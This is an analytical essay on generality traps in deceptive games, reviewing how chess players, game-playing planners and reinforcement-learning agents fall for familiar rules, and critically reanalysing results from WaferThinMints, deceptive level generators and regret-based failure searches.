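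The same researchers recorded the players' eye movements to find out what the players were doing in those seconds (*Why good thoughts block better ones*, 2008). Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that the players were Candidate Masters, and that none of those who saw the board with two solutions found the shorter one. These players said they were searching for an alternative, but they kept looking back at the squares that matter for the smothered mate and spent little time on those that matter only for the shorter solution. A second group, who saw the board without the smothered mate, at first looked at both sets of squares equally. They began to concentrate on the squares that matter for the shorter solution shortly before announcing it.

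Bilalić and colleagues conclude that a familiar idea draws a person's attention to whatever supports it, without the person noticing. Only five players in this experiment saw the board with two solutions, so the evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

If this explanation is right, the players did check before acting, but the familiar idea influenced which squares they checked. Planning agents that use learned rules to decide which moves to simulate have the same weakness.

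Unlike a generality trap, the chess problem still lets the player win with the familiar move, since the smothered mate only takes two moves longer. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 unrated club players to see what happens when the familiar move is bad. In one position, the familiar move was good but second best, and eight players in each group chose it. In three other positions, it was a blunder, and no expert chose it and most club players avoided it.

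Sheridan and Reingold suggest that when a familiar idea is a blunder, players look ahead, see that it fails, and so have a reason to search elsewhere. This is encouraging, because following the rule at the exception in a generality trap always harms the player. However, the second-best move appeared in only one position, which every player saw before the three blunders, so something other than the severity of the mistake may have made the difference. The explanation also assumes that the player can foresee the bad result, which a learning agent without a forward model cannot do.

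A cue can itself become a rule that people apply without checking. In their third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues gave twelve specialists in one line of play three similar positions. In the first, a standard plan was correct. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and made the plan bad, as all twelve recognised. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but other changes had made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it and none of the other seven players did. Most of those seven mentioned the plan but rejected it, misled by the exception they had learned, that the plan is bad when the bishop is on that square.

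### Are more sophisticated agents easier to deceive?

Anderson and colleagues argue in their 2018 paper that the better an agent becomes at exploiting typical features of games, the more susceptible it becomes to games that lack them. They support this with the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Bontrager and colleagues make the same point about the game WaferThinMints, calling it a good example of more advanced programs becoming more vulnerable.

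Under the no-free-lunch theorem, all search methods do equally well for the same number of trials when their results are averaged over every possible problem, with each problem weighted equally. Any advantage on one group of problems therefore comes with an equal disadvantage on the rest.

Assuming that all combinations of outcomes are equally likely is a strong condition, because it makes learning pointless. Suppose that each of ten mints is either good or deadly, and that all 1,024 combinations are equally likely. After nine good mints, two combinations remain, one with a good tenth mint and one with a deadly one. Both are equally likely, so the first nine mints carry no information about the last. An agent that concludes "mints are good" predicts the tenth no better than one that concludes the opposite.

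Nobody plays games drawn from such a set. Most of the problems in it have no pattern, and a sophisticated agent's losses on those could offset its whole advantage elsewhere. It could therefore beat a simpler agent on every game that anyone has ever built, including the traps, without contradicting the theorem. Anderson and colleagues note that naturally occurring problems tend to belong to a restricted class in which deception is limited. That restriction gives agents a good reason to use general rules, but it also means that the condition the theorem needs does not hold.

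Anderson and colleagues' own results only weakly support the claim that sophisticated assumptions make an agent easier to deceive. They ran 36 agents on 11 levels of their deceptive games and ranked them mainly by the number of levels on which an agent played rationally at least once. Six agents that usually finish near the top of the GVGAI competition came 2nd, 4th, 7th, 8th, 9th and 15th, and Anderson and colleagues take these lower placings as a sign that the claim is true. But all six finished in the upper half, while depth-first search, one of the simplest methods in the test, came last without a single rational run. The winner, IceLab, was also a sophisticated agent, one that switches between algorithms. The official competition ranks agents differently, which could account for some of the change in placings.

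The chess results point the other way. Grandmasters were the least affected by the familiar mate. Bilalić and colleagues also tried the board with two solutions on several players below Candidate Master, and all of them failed, so there was no sign that knowing less protects a player. (Many of those players might have missed the short mate anyway.)

It is true, more narrowly, that a rule can mislead only an agent that has it. A beginner who has never heard of the smothered mate, for example, cannot fixate on it. An agent that becomes more sophisticated by adding rules gives a designer more to exploit, but sophistication can also come from deeper search, finer cues or a habit of checking, which make the same traps less effective. Anderson and colleagues' claim that a designer could build a game to defeat any agent on their list is better supported. It follows from the designer's knowledge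 of the agent, and it applies to simple agents as much as to advanced ones.

### Mints and the problem of induction

Bontrager and colleagues give a second argument that the trap is unavoidable. An agent without a forward model has to generalise from experience. If it eats nine mints safely, it has good evidence that mints are good, but the tenth kills it. Bontrager and colleagues connect this with the philosophical problem of induction, citing David Hume and Bertrand Russell, and say there is a consensus that induction does not work in general and that there is no real way around the problem.

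Hume asked what justifies induction, the step from past cases to future ones. He argued that any appeal to the past success of such reasoning already assumes what it is meant to prove. Russell illustrated the problem with a chicken that has learned to expect food from the man who feeds it every day, until one day he wrings its neck. Philosophers still disagree about how to answer Hume. But even if he is right that induction lacks a certain kind of justification, it can still work very well in practice.

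The comparison does fit an agent's first game. If the agent has never eaten with a full bar, then "mints are good" and "mints are good until the bar is full" are both consistent with everything it has observed, so it has no reason to prefer the second rule. A human player might be suspicious of a bar that is nearly full, but that suspicion comes from other games.

The comparison with Russell's chicken stops holding after the first few deaths, because the chicken dies once, whereas a learning agent plays thousands of games and keeps what it learned from each death. Mints are always fatal when the bar is full and only then, so the exception is as regular as the rule. An agent that sees the bar can learn the exception by ordinary induction, provided it generalises over mints eaten with a full bar instead of over all mints. It is difficult to pick out the right class of cases from a limited number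 of examples, but better training can help.

If the agent can't see the bar and doesn't remember earlier mints, it would learn from further deaths only how often mints are fatal on average, so it could learn to eat them less often but not when to stop.

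## How to build a game that sets the trap

A designer can build the trap in five steps: choose a rule worth learning, make it earn reward often, add a rare exception in which following the rule loses more than it earned, decide whether to give the agent a cue and how visible to make it, and check that a policy using any cue provided can win. These choices determine what an agent's failure means.

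### The five steps

A rule is worth learning if the agent meets the same object often and the same action is nearly always right. The reward should also follow immediately, so that the agent can connect it with the action. The rule "Eat mints" meets these conditions. An agent might never form a rule about an object that turns up only twice in a game, because the rule would save it so little work.

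Following the rule then has to earn rewards often enough for the agent to adopt it before meeting the exception. How often depends on the agent. A planning agent with a table of objects may rate mints as good after a few simulated collisions, while a neural network usually needs many games. The designer can't just keep adding safe cases, though, because a beginner that eats at random would almost never reach a deadly twentieth mint.

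The size of the penalty is harder to set than it looks. Suppose the rule earns r points on each of k ordinary occasions and loses L points at the exception. The exception costs more than the rule earned if

L > k × r.

WaferThinMints meets this condition under the 2019 scoring, since 20 is more than 9. But the condition also makes the rule's average reward over a full game negative, so an agent that relies on that average will abandon the rule. The trap therefore works best on agents that form the rule before they meet the exception, either within a single game or in training that rarely reaches it.

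A designer who wants to catch other agents too can put the exception in only some of the games. Suppose the player's bar is red in one game out of ten, and the tenth mint is deadly in that game but worth a point in the rest. An agent that always eats ten mints scores 10 in nine games and −11 in the other, an average of 7.9. Following the rule now scores well on average, although it still loses more points than it gained whenever the exception comes up. An agent that heeds the red bar averages 9.9.

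The fourth step is to decide how visible to make the sign that this case is different. A number in the corner of the screen would be harder to overlook than a small bar. If an agent dies when the sign is small but not when it is large, it probably had trouble seeing the sign. If it dies either way, the cause is more likely to be what it learned or when it checks the sign. With no sign, the agent would have to count, which makes the game a test of memory that an agent without memory cannot pass.

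Finally, the designer has to check that a player who heeds the cue can win. This is obvious on the 2018 levels of WaferThinMints, because the player can eat nine mints and stop, but less obvious in games with chance or opponents.

### Two design choices in WaferThinMints

Bontrager and colleagues used randomly dropped mints to stop agents from memorising a route. This only partly worked, because each game still starts with mints in the same room, and their agent learned to rush there.

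Shuffling the mints before each game and leaving out the waiter would also stop players from memorising routes, and no careful player would die by accident. But players would no longer have to decide when to eat, because being full early would not put them in danger.

Anderson and colleagues built two levels, one with an exit and one without, to compare how the deception affected performance. Far fewer agents reached nine points on the level with the exit. But the exit only adds a greed trap. The generality trap is the same on both levels, so the comparison cannot measure its effect.

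An agent that leaves after four mints scores low and counts as a failure, although it never followed "eat mints" to the point where the rule is harmful. An agent that dies on the tenth mint also counts as a failure. A designer cannot tell from the number of successful runs alone whether an agent prefers quick wins or follows a bad rule about mints. A designer who keeps the exit should therefore also record how each game ended and how many mints the player had eaten.

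### Generating traps for existing games

Designing traps by hand is slow, and one or two games are too few to show much about agents in general. *Deceptive Level Generator* (Zafar, Mujtaba and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that builds trap levels for games already in the GVGAI collection. The program keeps each game's rules and changes only where objects are placed on a 12-by-12 grid.

For a greed trap, the program divides the grid into a larger, safe part and a narrower part that mixes collectible items with harmful objects. For a smoothness trap, it builds an easy path, which puts the player close to the goal and to items worth collecting, and a long, dangerous path.

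The generality trap needs three levels. On the first two, the program keeps enemies away from the goal so that the player can win without fighting. The player should conclude that fighting is useless. On the third, the program puts the enemies beside the goal, where a player that has learned to ignore them should be unprepared.

Unlike WaferThinMints, this game puts the ordinary cases and the exception in separate levels. The designer can choose exactly how much practice the agent gets before the exception, and the enemies near the goal are a visible cue. But the design works only if the agent remembers the earlier levels.

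Zafar and colleagues went through 91 games and found 31 that suited their method. In the others, the generated levels were unplayable, lacked a necessary resource, or had no suitable setting for the traps. They then tested ten agents on five games: Zelda, CatPult, CakyBaky, DigDug and SolarFox. The most successful agent, Number27, which combines several algorithms, won 52% of its plays. Two others won 40%, and the remaining seven won between 8% and 28%. No agent succeeded at SolarFox, in which the player steers a spaceship that cannot stop.

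These percentages come from few plays. Zafar and colleagues say that they ran each agent several times on each level, but they also give a total of 250 plays. Ten agents playing five games (three for the generality trap and one for each of the others) with five levels each would reach that total by playing each level once. Every win rate they report is a multiple of 4%, which is consistent with 25 plays per agent. Number27 would then have won 13 of its 25 plays.

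Only five of those 25 plays were on a level that contained the surprise. Another ten were on the levels that prepare for it, and the remaining ten were on greed and smoothness traps. Zafar and colleagues give a single win rate for all 25. They also name each agent's main weaknesses, which include generality traps for three of the ten agents, but without separate win rates a reader cannot tell how strong the effect was.

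A more basic problem is that these are planning agents, which start each level afresh and learn nothing from earlier ones. However often they win the first two levels without fighting, they bring no rule about fighting to the third, so the third level can't trap them with an exception.

For example, the weakest agent looks one move ahead and won 8% of its plays. Zafar and colleagues list all three traps as its weakness, but it has no general rule about enemies that could mislead it. It more likely loses because the goal is usually more than one move away. Similarly, any agent may do worse on the third level simply because enemies next to the goal make a level harder.

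The rule "fighting is useless" may not suit most of the games. As Zafar and colleagues describe them, only Zelda gives the player a weapon. In a game where the player cannot fight, the rule is always true, and moving the enemies doesn't create an exception.

The three-level design still suits agents that do learn. Half of them could practise on the two levels with distant enemies, and the other half on equally difficult levels with enemies near the goal. If both halves then played the same final level, the difference between their results would measure the effect of the rule rather than the level's difficulty.

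### Deceptive levels for Angry Birds

None of this work checked whether the generated levels could be won, but a later generator for Angry Birds does. In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs sheltered by structures of wood, stone and ice. The player wins by killing all the pigs and cannot change the order of the birds.

Stephenson and Renz (2018), in *Deceptive angry birds*, observed that most programs that play Angry Birds look for a good next shot and don't plan a sequence. They made levels by hand for six kinds of deception, in which a shot that seems good leads to a worse outcome. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Level Generation for Angry Birds*, generated levels automatically for the same six kinds.

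Their program collects structures from existing levels, fires at each one in a fixed set of ways, and records what happens. It then combines structures according to a template. The template for "non-greedy actions", for example, pairs an easy-to-destroy structure that holds many pigs with a hard-to-destroy one that holds fewer. Each structure needs a different type of bird, and the birds for the hard one come first. A player that starts with the easy structure, to kill as many pigs as possible, uses up the birds it needs for the hard one.

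Because the program knows how each structure responds to each shot, it produces a solution together with the level. Gamage and colleagues used this to measure three properties:

- *Stability* is the share of levels in which nothing is moving after two seconds of simulation. It was between 0.96 and 1.00 for the six kinds of deception, with 100 levels of each.
- *Solvability* is the share of levels that the intended solution actually solves. It was between 0.81 and 0.95, with 50 levels of each kind. Some solutions fail because a structure can collapse differently once the program has moved it to a new position.
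- The *deception score* is the average share of other known strategies that fail. It was between 0.89 and 0.97, using ten variants of common ways to play.

They normally discard levels that fail the checks for stability and solvability, but switched the checks off in order to take these measurements.

The deception score needs some care. If P is 1 when a strategy solves a level and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one level with T strategies is

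(1/T) × the sum of (1 − P) over the T strategies.

A score of 0.95 means that an average of 0.5 out of ten strategies solve the level by other means. But an impossible level would get a perfect score of 1, because every strategy fails on it. The score measures how few ways there are to win, not whether the level tempts anyone into a particular mistake.

Impossible levels probably had little effect on the deception scores here. The non-greedy levels had the lowest solvability, 0.81, and a deception score of 0.95. Even if the remaining 19% were all impossible and scored 1, the other levels would still average about 0.94.

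Gamage and colleagues also had three competition programs play 300 generated levels and 30 handmade ones. For every kind of deception, the average success rates on the two sets differed by less than 10 percentage points. They take this as evidence that the generated levels resemble the handmade ones, but with only about five handmade levels of each kind, one extra win changes the average by almost 7 points. They also write that the levels with TNT explosives were equally hard in both sets, but their table shows a difference of about 9 points for those levels. The table shows no difference for another kind, in which the player has to activate a bird's special power at the right moment.

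The non-greedy levels are greed traps, since taking an attractive early shot makes the full win impossible. Most of the other kinds of level test whether a program can predict physical effects, such as a falling block killing a pig. They don't involve a rule that usually works and then fails.

The TNT levels come closest to a generality trap. In one of the two templates, the player wins by hitting the explosives, but in the other, the explosives stand in a structure without pigs, and hitting them wastes a bird that the player needs. A designer could give an agent many levels from the first template and a few from the second, so that "hit the explosives" would be a sensible rule with critical exceptions. Gamage and colleagues did not test the templates in this way.

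### Searching for the exceptions an agent already has

These designers all began by guessing which shortcut an agent takes. A designer can also start with a finished agent and search automatically for situations in which it fails. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues made a similar suggestion, to evolve new games that separate existing agents from one another as sharply as possible.

MADRID (*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, 2024) does this with situations in a single game. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes its use on TiZero, an agent that had trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football and had beaten earlier agents by a wide margin.

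A situation is a set of starting positions for the ball and for every player except the goalkeepers. MADRID measures how badly TiZero handles it by its *regret*, the gap between TiZero's result and the best possible one. Nobody knows the best possible result in football, so Samvelyan used 51 reference players instead: 48 versions of TiZero saved at different points in its training, and three simple programs supplied with the game. The estimate is

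regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero),

where V is the average result for the first player named against the second, counting 1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 for neither. Suppose that a reference player scores against TiZero in three of four attempts and never concedes, and that TiZero, starting from the same position against a copy of itself, scores once and concedes once. The values are 0.75 and 0, so the regret is 0.75.

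The search stores situations in an archive, with one place for each combination of 160 areas of the pitch and the 51 reference players. At each step it does the following:

1. Pick a stored situation and the reference player that goes with it.
2. Shift the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Play a short stretch of the game four times to estimate the regret.
4. Store the new situation if its place in the archive is empty or holds one with lower regret.

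Dividing the archive by location keeps the search from returning many versions of the same mistake. Building on earlier finds also matters. A version that kept the archive but drew every new situation from scratch did almost as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind. Situations chosen purely at random gave an average regret slightly below zero, because TiZero is better than the reference players in most positions.

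A nominally weaker player did better than TiZero in about 90% of the situations that MADRID found. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles when a better position was available, and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal.

One of TiZero's failures looks very much like a generality trap. Its players sprint all the time and defend mainly by blocking opponents, not by tackling them. This beat strong opponents, but in one situation three defenders failed to stop a single player who walked past them with the ball and scored. "Always sprint" seems to work against fast opponents and fail against slow ones, and the opponent's speed is a visible cue. To confirm this, a researcher would have to vary only the opponent's speed.

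Reference players also partly check whether a situation is solvable. In a hopeless situation, the reference player does no better than TiZero, so the regret is about zero and there is no reason to keep it in the search. By contrast, a hopeless level would look ideal under the deception score for Angry Birds.

The search's weak point is that luck can inflate its regret estimates. Suppose TiZero and a reference player are equally good in some situation, each scoring in 30% of attempts and never conceding. With four attempts each, the estimated regret will still be 0.5 or more about one time in eight. A search that always keeps the highest estimate will collect such cases, so a tester should replay each stored situation many times before drawing conclusions from it.

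Work from 2026 uses related searches mainly to improve agents. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, look for board positions that an agent misjudges and restart its training games from there. They define regret differently, as the squared gap between the agent's evaluation of each move it chose and the final result, averaged from that position to the end of the game. When they used this method to continue training an already strong agent for Go on a small board, its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%, while two comparison methods brought no improvement. Their measure takes little compute because it needs no reference players. But a large gap shows that the agent mispredicted the result, which doesn't mean it had a better move.

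*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that moves objects, lights and the camera to find scenes in which robot-control models fail. The program repairs scenes that no longer match the instruction. For example, if the robot has to pick up the bowl next to the plate and a change has separated the two, the program moves them back together with the smallest possible correction. It then runs the model four times on each scene, and gives the scene no credit if all four attempts fail.

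That last rule exists because scenes in which a model fails are easy to find and often useless. When Zhao and colleagues sampled scenes from the whole permitted range, they found no scene in 3,200 attempts that one model sometimes failed and sometimes passed. For generality traps, however, the rule would discard the clearest cases. An agent that eats the tenth mint every time fails all four attempts, so the search would reject the game as impossible. A separate player that can win, as in MADRID, is better evidence that the game is winnable.

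### Controls for a fair test

An agent that does badly in a trap game may have applied a general rule where it doesn't hold, or it may just be bad at the game. To tell which, a tester needs a matched game that differs only in lacking the exception. A matched version of WaferThinMints would have the same board, waiter and green bar, but the tenth mint would be worth a point like the others. If an agent eats three mints in both versions, the trap doesn't explain its low score. If it eats fifteen in the matched game and dies on the tenth in the original, the rule is the likely cause.

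The bar should also fill up in the matched game. Otherwise the two versions would look different, and that alone might change an agent's behavior. Neither the two levels by Anderson and colleagues nor the levels by Zafar and colleagues include such a comparison.

The tester also has to know how often the exception comes up. In WaferThinMints this depends on how many mints the agent eats, since an agent that seldom eats nine will seldom face a tenth. Its clean record is then weak evidence of what it would do when full. The tester can solve this by starting some test games with a full bar and a mint on the next square, and reporting those games separately from the ordinary ones. For learning agents, the designer should also fix the share of training games that contain the exception, so that testers can compare an agent that met it in one game out of ten with an agent that met it in one out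 of a thousand.

Running more test games also gives a better estimate of how often an agent fails. Anderson and colleagues ran each agent ten times on each level in their main experiment. If an agent whose play is partly random avoids the mistake in all ten runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, since an agent that fails that often has about a 5% chance of ten clean runs (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). A hundred clean runs would lower the limit to about 3%.

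The simplest way to check that the game is solvable is to write a short program that follows the intended policy and let it play. In the version of WaferThinMints with a waiter, even a careful player can die, so the tester should run the program many times and compare other agents with its average score rather than a perfect nine.

The program should also get only the information the tested agent gets. If a planning agent wins by simulating the next step, that shows only that the game can be won with a forward model. The tester has to show that the screen contains enough information to win if the tested agent sees nothing else.

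## What planning and learning agents did in WaferThinMints

Most planning agents easily avoided the tenth mint. For the first test of the game, Anderson and colleagues ran each of 36 agents from past GVGAI competitions ten times on each of the two levels. They replaced any run in which the framework disqualified the agent. To succeed, an agent had to finish alive with nine points.

On the level without an exit, 235 of the 360 runs succeeded. Twenty-one agents succeeded in all ten of their runs, ten succeeded in none, and only five had mixed results.

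On the level with an exit, only 48 of the 360 runs succeeded, and the number of agents with at least one success fell from 26 to 8. Fifteen agents went from ten successes out of ten to none. These agents had collected nine mints and stopped on the other level, so a bad rule about mints is unlikely to explain their failures. Anderson and colleagues attribute the drop to the greed trap that the exit adds.

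Four agents (IceLab, YoloBot, YBCriber and adrienctx) succeeded in every run on both levels, so it is still possible to score nine points when the exit is present. Two of the other four, HillClimber and simulatedAnnealing, each succeeded once with the exit and never without it, which looks like luck.

### Three suspicious failures

Anderson and colleagues report that bladerunner, AtheneAI and SJA86 failed on both levels, though all three did reasonably well on other games. They infer that these agents build some simplified model of the game's states, and that the model relies on a general assumption that does not hold in WaferThinMints. On this view, the agents that succeeded did so because a tree search does not carry conclusions over from one state to another.

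This would be the clearest case of a generality trap catching a planning agent, but the evidence is weak because Anderson and colleagues do not report whether the three agents ate a tenth mint or never collected nine.

They later ran 25 of the agents ten more times and published totals out of 20. The table below shows how the three suspected agents and some others did in the version without an exit. The last column gives each agent's total successes on the nine levels of the other deceptive games in the first experiment.

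| Agent | Type | No exit, first 10 runs | No exit, 20 runs | Nine other levels, 90 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bladerunner | Portfolio | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| AtheneAI | Not given | 0 | Not included | 37 |
| SJA86 | Monte Carlo tree search | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| TomVodo | Monte Carlo tree search | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Greedy Search | Tree search | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| BFS | Best-first search | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| simulatedAnnealing | Simulated annealing | 0 | 0 | 16 |
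| Return42 | Portfolio | 10 | 20 | 41 |
| YBCriber | Portfolio | 10 | 20 | 35 |

Agents without general rules failed just as badly. Of the ten agents with no success in the first experiment, six are plain search methods: greedy search, best-first search, depth-first search, iterative deepening, hill climbing and simulated annealing. Judging by their labels, none of them learns anything about objects. Anderson and colleagues had expected agents that greedily check the next reward to do well, but greedy search failed in all 20 of its runs.

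One could defend the inference by arguing that the plain searches are weak agents, so their failures need no special explanation, while the three suspected agents are good ones that fail at this game in particular. This argument works for bladerunner and AtheneAI, which succeeded in about 40% of their runs on the other levels. It doesn't work well for SJA86, which had 18 successes elsewhere, one fewer than greedy search, although on more levels.

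The agents that passed also weaken the inference. According to Bontrager and colleagues, Return42 and YBCriber both learn rules about a game while playing it. Both succeeded in every run without an exit. So learning rules did not always make an agent fail on this level, and an agent could fail without learning any.

The additional runs further weaken the case against SJA86. It succeeded in 8 of 20 runs, as did TomVodo, another Monte Carlo tree search agent, which Anderson and colleagues do not suspect of generalising. The totals out of 20 appear to include the original ten runs, because every number outside the game Invest is consistent with this. If so, SJA86 succeeded once in its first ten runs and seven times in the next ten. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time.

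The two sets of figures for Invest contradict each other. Bladerunner drops from 10 successes out of 10 to none out of 20, and SJA86 rises from none out of 10 to 16 out of 20. These changes look too large to be chance, and they are impossible if the second set includes the runs in the first. Bladerunner's 36 successes on other games include 10 from Invest, so the conflict affects the claim that bladerunner normally plays well.

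Bladerunner remains the best candidate of the three, since it failed in all 20 runs but did well on the first level of DeceptiCoins. But it is a *portfolio agent*, meaning it chooses among several algorithms to suit the game. The five other portfolio agents in the second experiment each succeeded in all 20 runs. Bladerunner may have chosen an unsuitable algorithm for WaferThinMints, which would produce the same 20 failures as a bad rule about mints.

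Reading the agents' code would help decide between these explanations. Anderson and colleagues label bladerunner and SJA86 with only one word each, warn that the labels are simple, and give none for AtheneAI. Public descriptions of the three agents are hard to find. A log of bladerunner's runs would also help if it recorded how many mints the agent had eaten and whether it had simulated its last move.

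### The 2019 test

Bontrager and colleagues tested six planning agents and a learning method called A2C on the version with a waiter, in which dying takes away 20 points. Each agent played about 150 times, and the researchers reported average scores instead of counting successes.

They do not report how often each agent died, but the scoring narrows it down. Only a player that has already eaten nine mints can die from another one, so every death leaves a final score of 9 − 20 = −11. If a share f of the games ends in death and the surviving games bring s points on average, the mean score is

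−11f + s(1 − f).

A surviving player has between 0 and 9 points. Setting s to each of these limits gives the lowest and highest death rates that fit an agent's mean score.

| Agent | Mean score | Possible share of games ending in death |
|---|---|---|
| NovelTS | 8.75 | 0–1% |
| sampleMCTS | 5.73 | 0–16% |
| YBCriber | 5.20 | 0–19% |
| aStar | 1.92 | 0–35% |
| Return42 | −2.66 | 24–58% |
| greedySearch | −5.15 | 47–71% |
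| A2C | −6.21 | 56–76% |

NovelTS, a tree search, came within a quarter of a point of the maximum score. This limits how far the waiter's random mints can explain other agents' low scores, because an agent with a forward model can avoid dying from them in about 99 games out of 100.

Greedy search, however, died in roughly half of its games or more. This result, from Bontrager and colleagues, doesn't fit their claim that agents that merely use a forward model to plan their next step do quite well in this game. A likely reason is that looking one step ahead lets an agent refuse a fatal mint but doesn't keep it out of a corner. An agent that takes every point as soon as it can is full early and must then avoid the waiter for the rest of the game.

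A2C finished last, and Bontrager and colleagues conclude that this kind of trap affects their learning agents much more severely than planning agents. The average of the six planners supports this conclusion, but greedy search beat A2C by an average of only 1.06 points. Each agent played about 150 games, and scores can differ by 20 points from one game to the next, so a gap of about that size would be expected from chance. At least one planning agent may therefore have been as bad at the game as A2C.

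### What happened to Return42

Return42 had a perfect record on the 2018 level without an exit, but its average in 2019 was negative. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that an agent like this may trust the rule it learned from the early mints and stop checking it in the forward model.

They present this as a possibility and do not report a game in which it happened. The change in Return42's results doesn't show it either, because almost everything else changed too. The 2018 level had no waiter, and an agent succeeded if it reached nine points at any time without eating a tenth mint. In 2019, an agent could do that and still lose if the waiter cornered it afterwards.

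The waiter also changes which algorithm Return42 runs. In his thesis, Anderson explains that the agent first works out whether a game involves chance. If it doesn't, the agent uses A*, a search for the best route, to reach objects it has marked as interesting. Otherwise, it relies on random walks, which try out random sequences of moves. The 2018 level has no waiter and so no obvious source of chance, so Return42 probably played it with A*. In 2019 it would have used random walks, which means its two results are in effect from different programs.

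The other agents' results suggest that a planner can stop doing well in the harder version even if it learns no rules. Bontrager and colleagues do not list the framework's own aStar agent among the rule learners. It had also succeeded in all its 2018 runs without an exit, but it averaged only 1.92 points in 2019. YBCriber, which does learn rules, averaged 5.20. If learned rules were the main cause of death, YBCriber should have done worse than aStar.

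Bontrager and colleagues' explanation could still be right for Return42. To test it, a researcher could force the agent to simulate every move onto a mint before making it. If the deaths stopped, the rule would be the cause. If Return42 kept dying at the same rate, the cause would be its random walks or its timing.

### How Bontrager and colleagues trained A2C

A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic) is a widely used method of *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error. The network receives the screen image and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with V, an estimate of the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting less.

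After every five steps, the training program compares what happened with what the network expected. If r₁ to r₅ are the rewards in those steps, s is the state at the start and s′ the state at the end, the difference is

A = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + γ⁴r₅ + γ⁵V(s′) − V(s),

where γ is the discount for each step of delay. A positive difference means that things went better than expected, and the program makes the first of those moves more likely in similar pictures. It works out the same kind of difference for the moves after it. A negative difference makes a move less likely. The program also adjusts V towards what actually happened.

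Bontrager and colleagues ran twelve copies of the game at the same time to collect experience faster. They trained five agents for each game, each starting from different random weights. In early trials of 20 million frames, agents usually stopped improving after two million, so the team settled on five million frames for all the games. They kept the default settings of a standard implementation and did not tune the method for these games.

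WaferThinMints was the exception to the rule about two million frames. The agents' scores were still fluctuating when training ended, and Bontrager and colleagues say more time might have helped. They attribute the fluctuation to the randomness the waiter adds, as does Anderson in his thesis.

### What the A2C agents learned

Bontrager and colleagues also watched recordings of the trained agents. At the start of each game, the agent rushes to the room with the first mints, a reliable source of points. It then tries to avoid the other mints until they trap it. It mostly stays in that room, where it is fairly safe, unless the waiter's mints drive it out.

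The agent had learned that mints are good at first and dangerous later, not that it should eat every mint. That lesson was roughly correct, but the agent ate at the wrong times. Bontrager and colleagues found no sign that it could wait until the end of the game, when eating is safer. They count this as a different kind of deception, which they call delayed gratification. A2C's score of −6.21 therefore reflects two weaknesses, and the recordings suggest that poor timing accounts for much of the low score.

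It is unclear whether the agent judged the danger by the green bar or by the number of mints on the board, but it also seemed to use its own position. In a typical game, the agent is full after it has been in the first room, so it can use its position instead of the bar.

One could tell these possibilities apart by editing the pictures the agent receives. If the agent behaves the same with the bar painted over, it is not using the bar. If adding mints in a distant corner makes a hungry agent stop eating, it is using the board to decide when to stop.

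A2C's discounting of future rewards may explain the bad timing without any mistaken rule about mints. The software's default discount factor is γ = 0.99 per step, so a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. Eating nine mints just before the end of a 500-step game is the best plan for the final score, but at the start of the game the training measure values it at only about 0.06 points.

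Rushing to the first room looks much better by that measure. Suppose the agent eats nine mints at once and the waiter kills it T steps later. Ignoring the few steps it takes to eat, the plan is worth

9 − 20 × 0.99^T.

This is positive if T is more than about 79. If the agent can usually survive for 80 steps after its meal, eating early and dying later counts as better than eating nothing, even though the final score is −11. Bontrager and colleagues saw this behaviour in the recordings: the agent ate early, avoided mints afterwards and eventually got trapped.

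A second setting could matter even more. Training programs for Atari games usually limit every reward to the range from −1 to +1. Bontrager and colleagues used the Atari set-up and do not mention whether they kept this limit. If they did, a death counted as the loss of only one point, and the agent had little reason to avoid the tenth mint. But in Invest, the same agents learned to repeatedly invest 3 points to get 5 back, which suggests that the limit was not in place. With it, each investment would have counted as losing 1 point and gaining 1.

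A2C's score is also hard to compare with the planners' scores, as Bontrager and colleagues say. The planners had a forward model and direct information about the objects but no training time, whereas A2C could practise for five million frames. The result shows that one learning method with default settings played this game badly after a fixed amount of practice. It is still unknown whether a better-trained agent would read the bar.

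### Later tests of the game

Anderson returned to WaferThinMints with 21 planning agents, most of them different from those of 2018. Each played 250 times, 50 times on each of five levels. He counted each win as a sign that the agent had avoided the trap. This test is weaker than the 2018 one, because on a level with an exit, an agent can win without eating any mints.

Anderson had expected search agents to find the game easy, and he concedes that this was slightly wrong. The win rates range from 0% to 100%. Return42 won 43.6% of its games and YoloBot 52.8%, although both had won every game on the 2018 level without an exit. A simple agent that looks one step ahead did better than both, winning 62.4%. Adrienctx won 99.2%, and one of Anderson's own agents won all 250 games.

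His own agents let several searches propose a move and then choose among the proposals. One agent combined a Monte Carlo tree search that pursues points with a second that favours unvisited squares. It won 39.2% of its games, compared with 82.4% for the ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. The same addition raised the win rate of OLETS, a different tree search, from 79.6% to 97.6%. These searches score future states by points, wins, losses and new squares, and don't use rules about what mints do, so success in WaferThinMints can change by about 40 percentage points for reasons unrelated to generalising.

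Doubling OLETS's planning time didn't improve its win rate either. It won 79.6% of its games with the usual 40 milliseconds per move and 73.6% with 80 milliseconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Li and colleagues report that a language-model agent won none of its games of WaferThinMints. They also report no wins in Pacman, Seaquest or Roguelike, so the result is more likely to reflect general difficulty with arcade games than a rule about mints.

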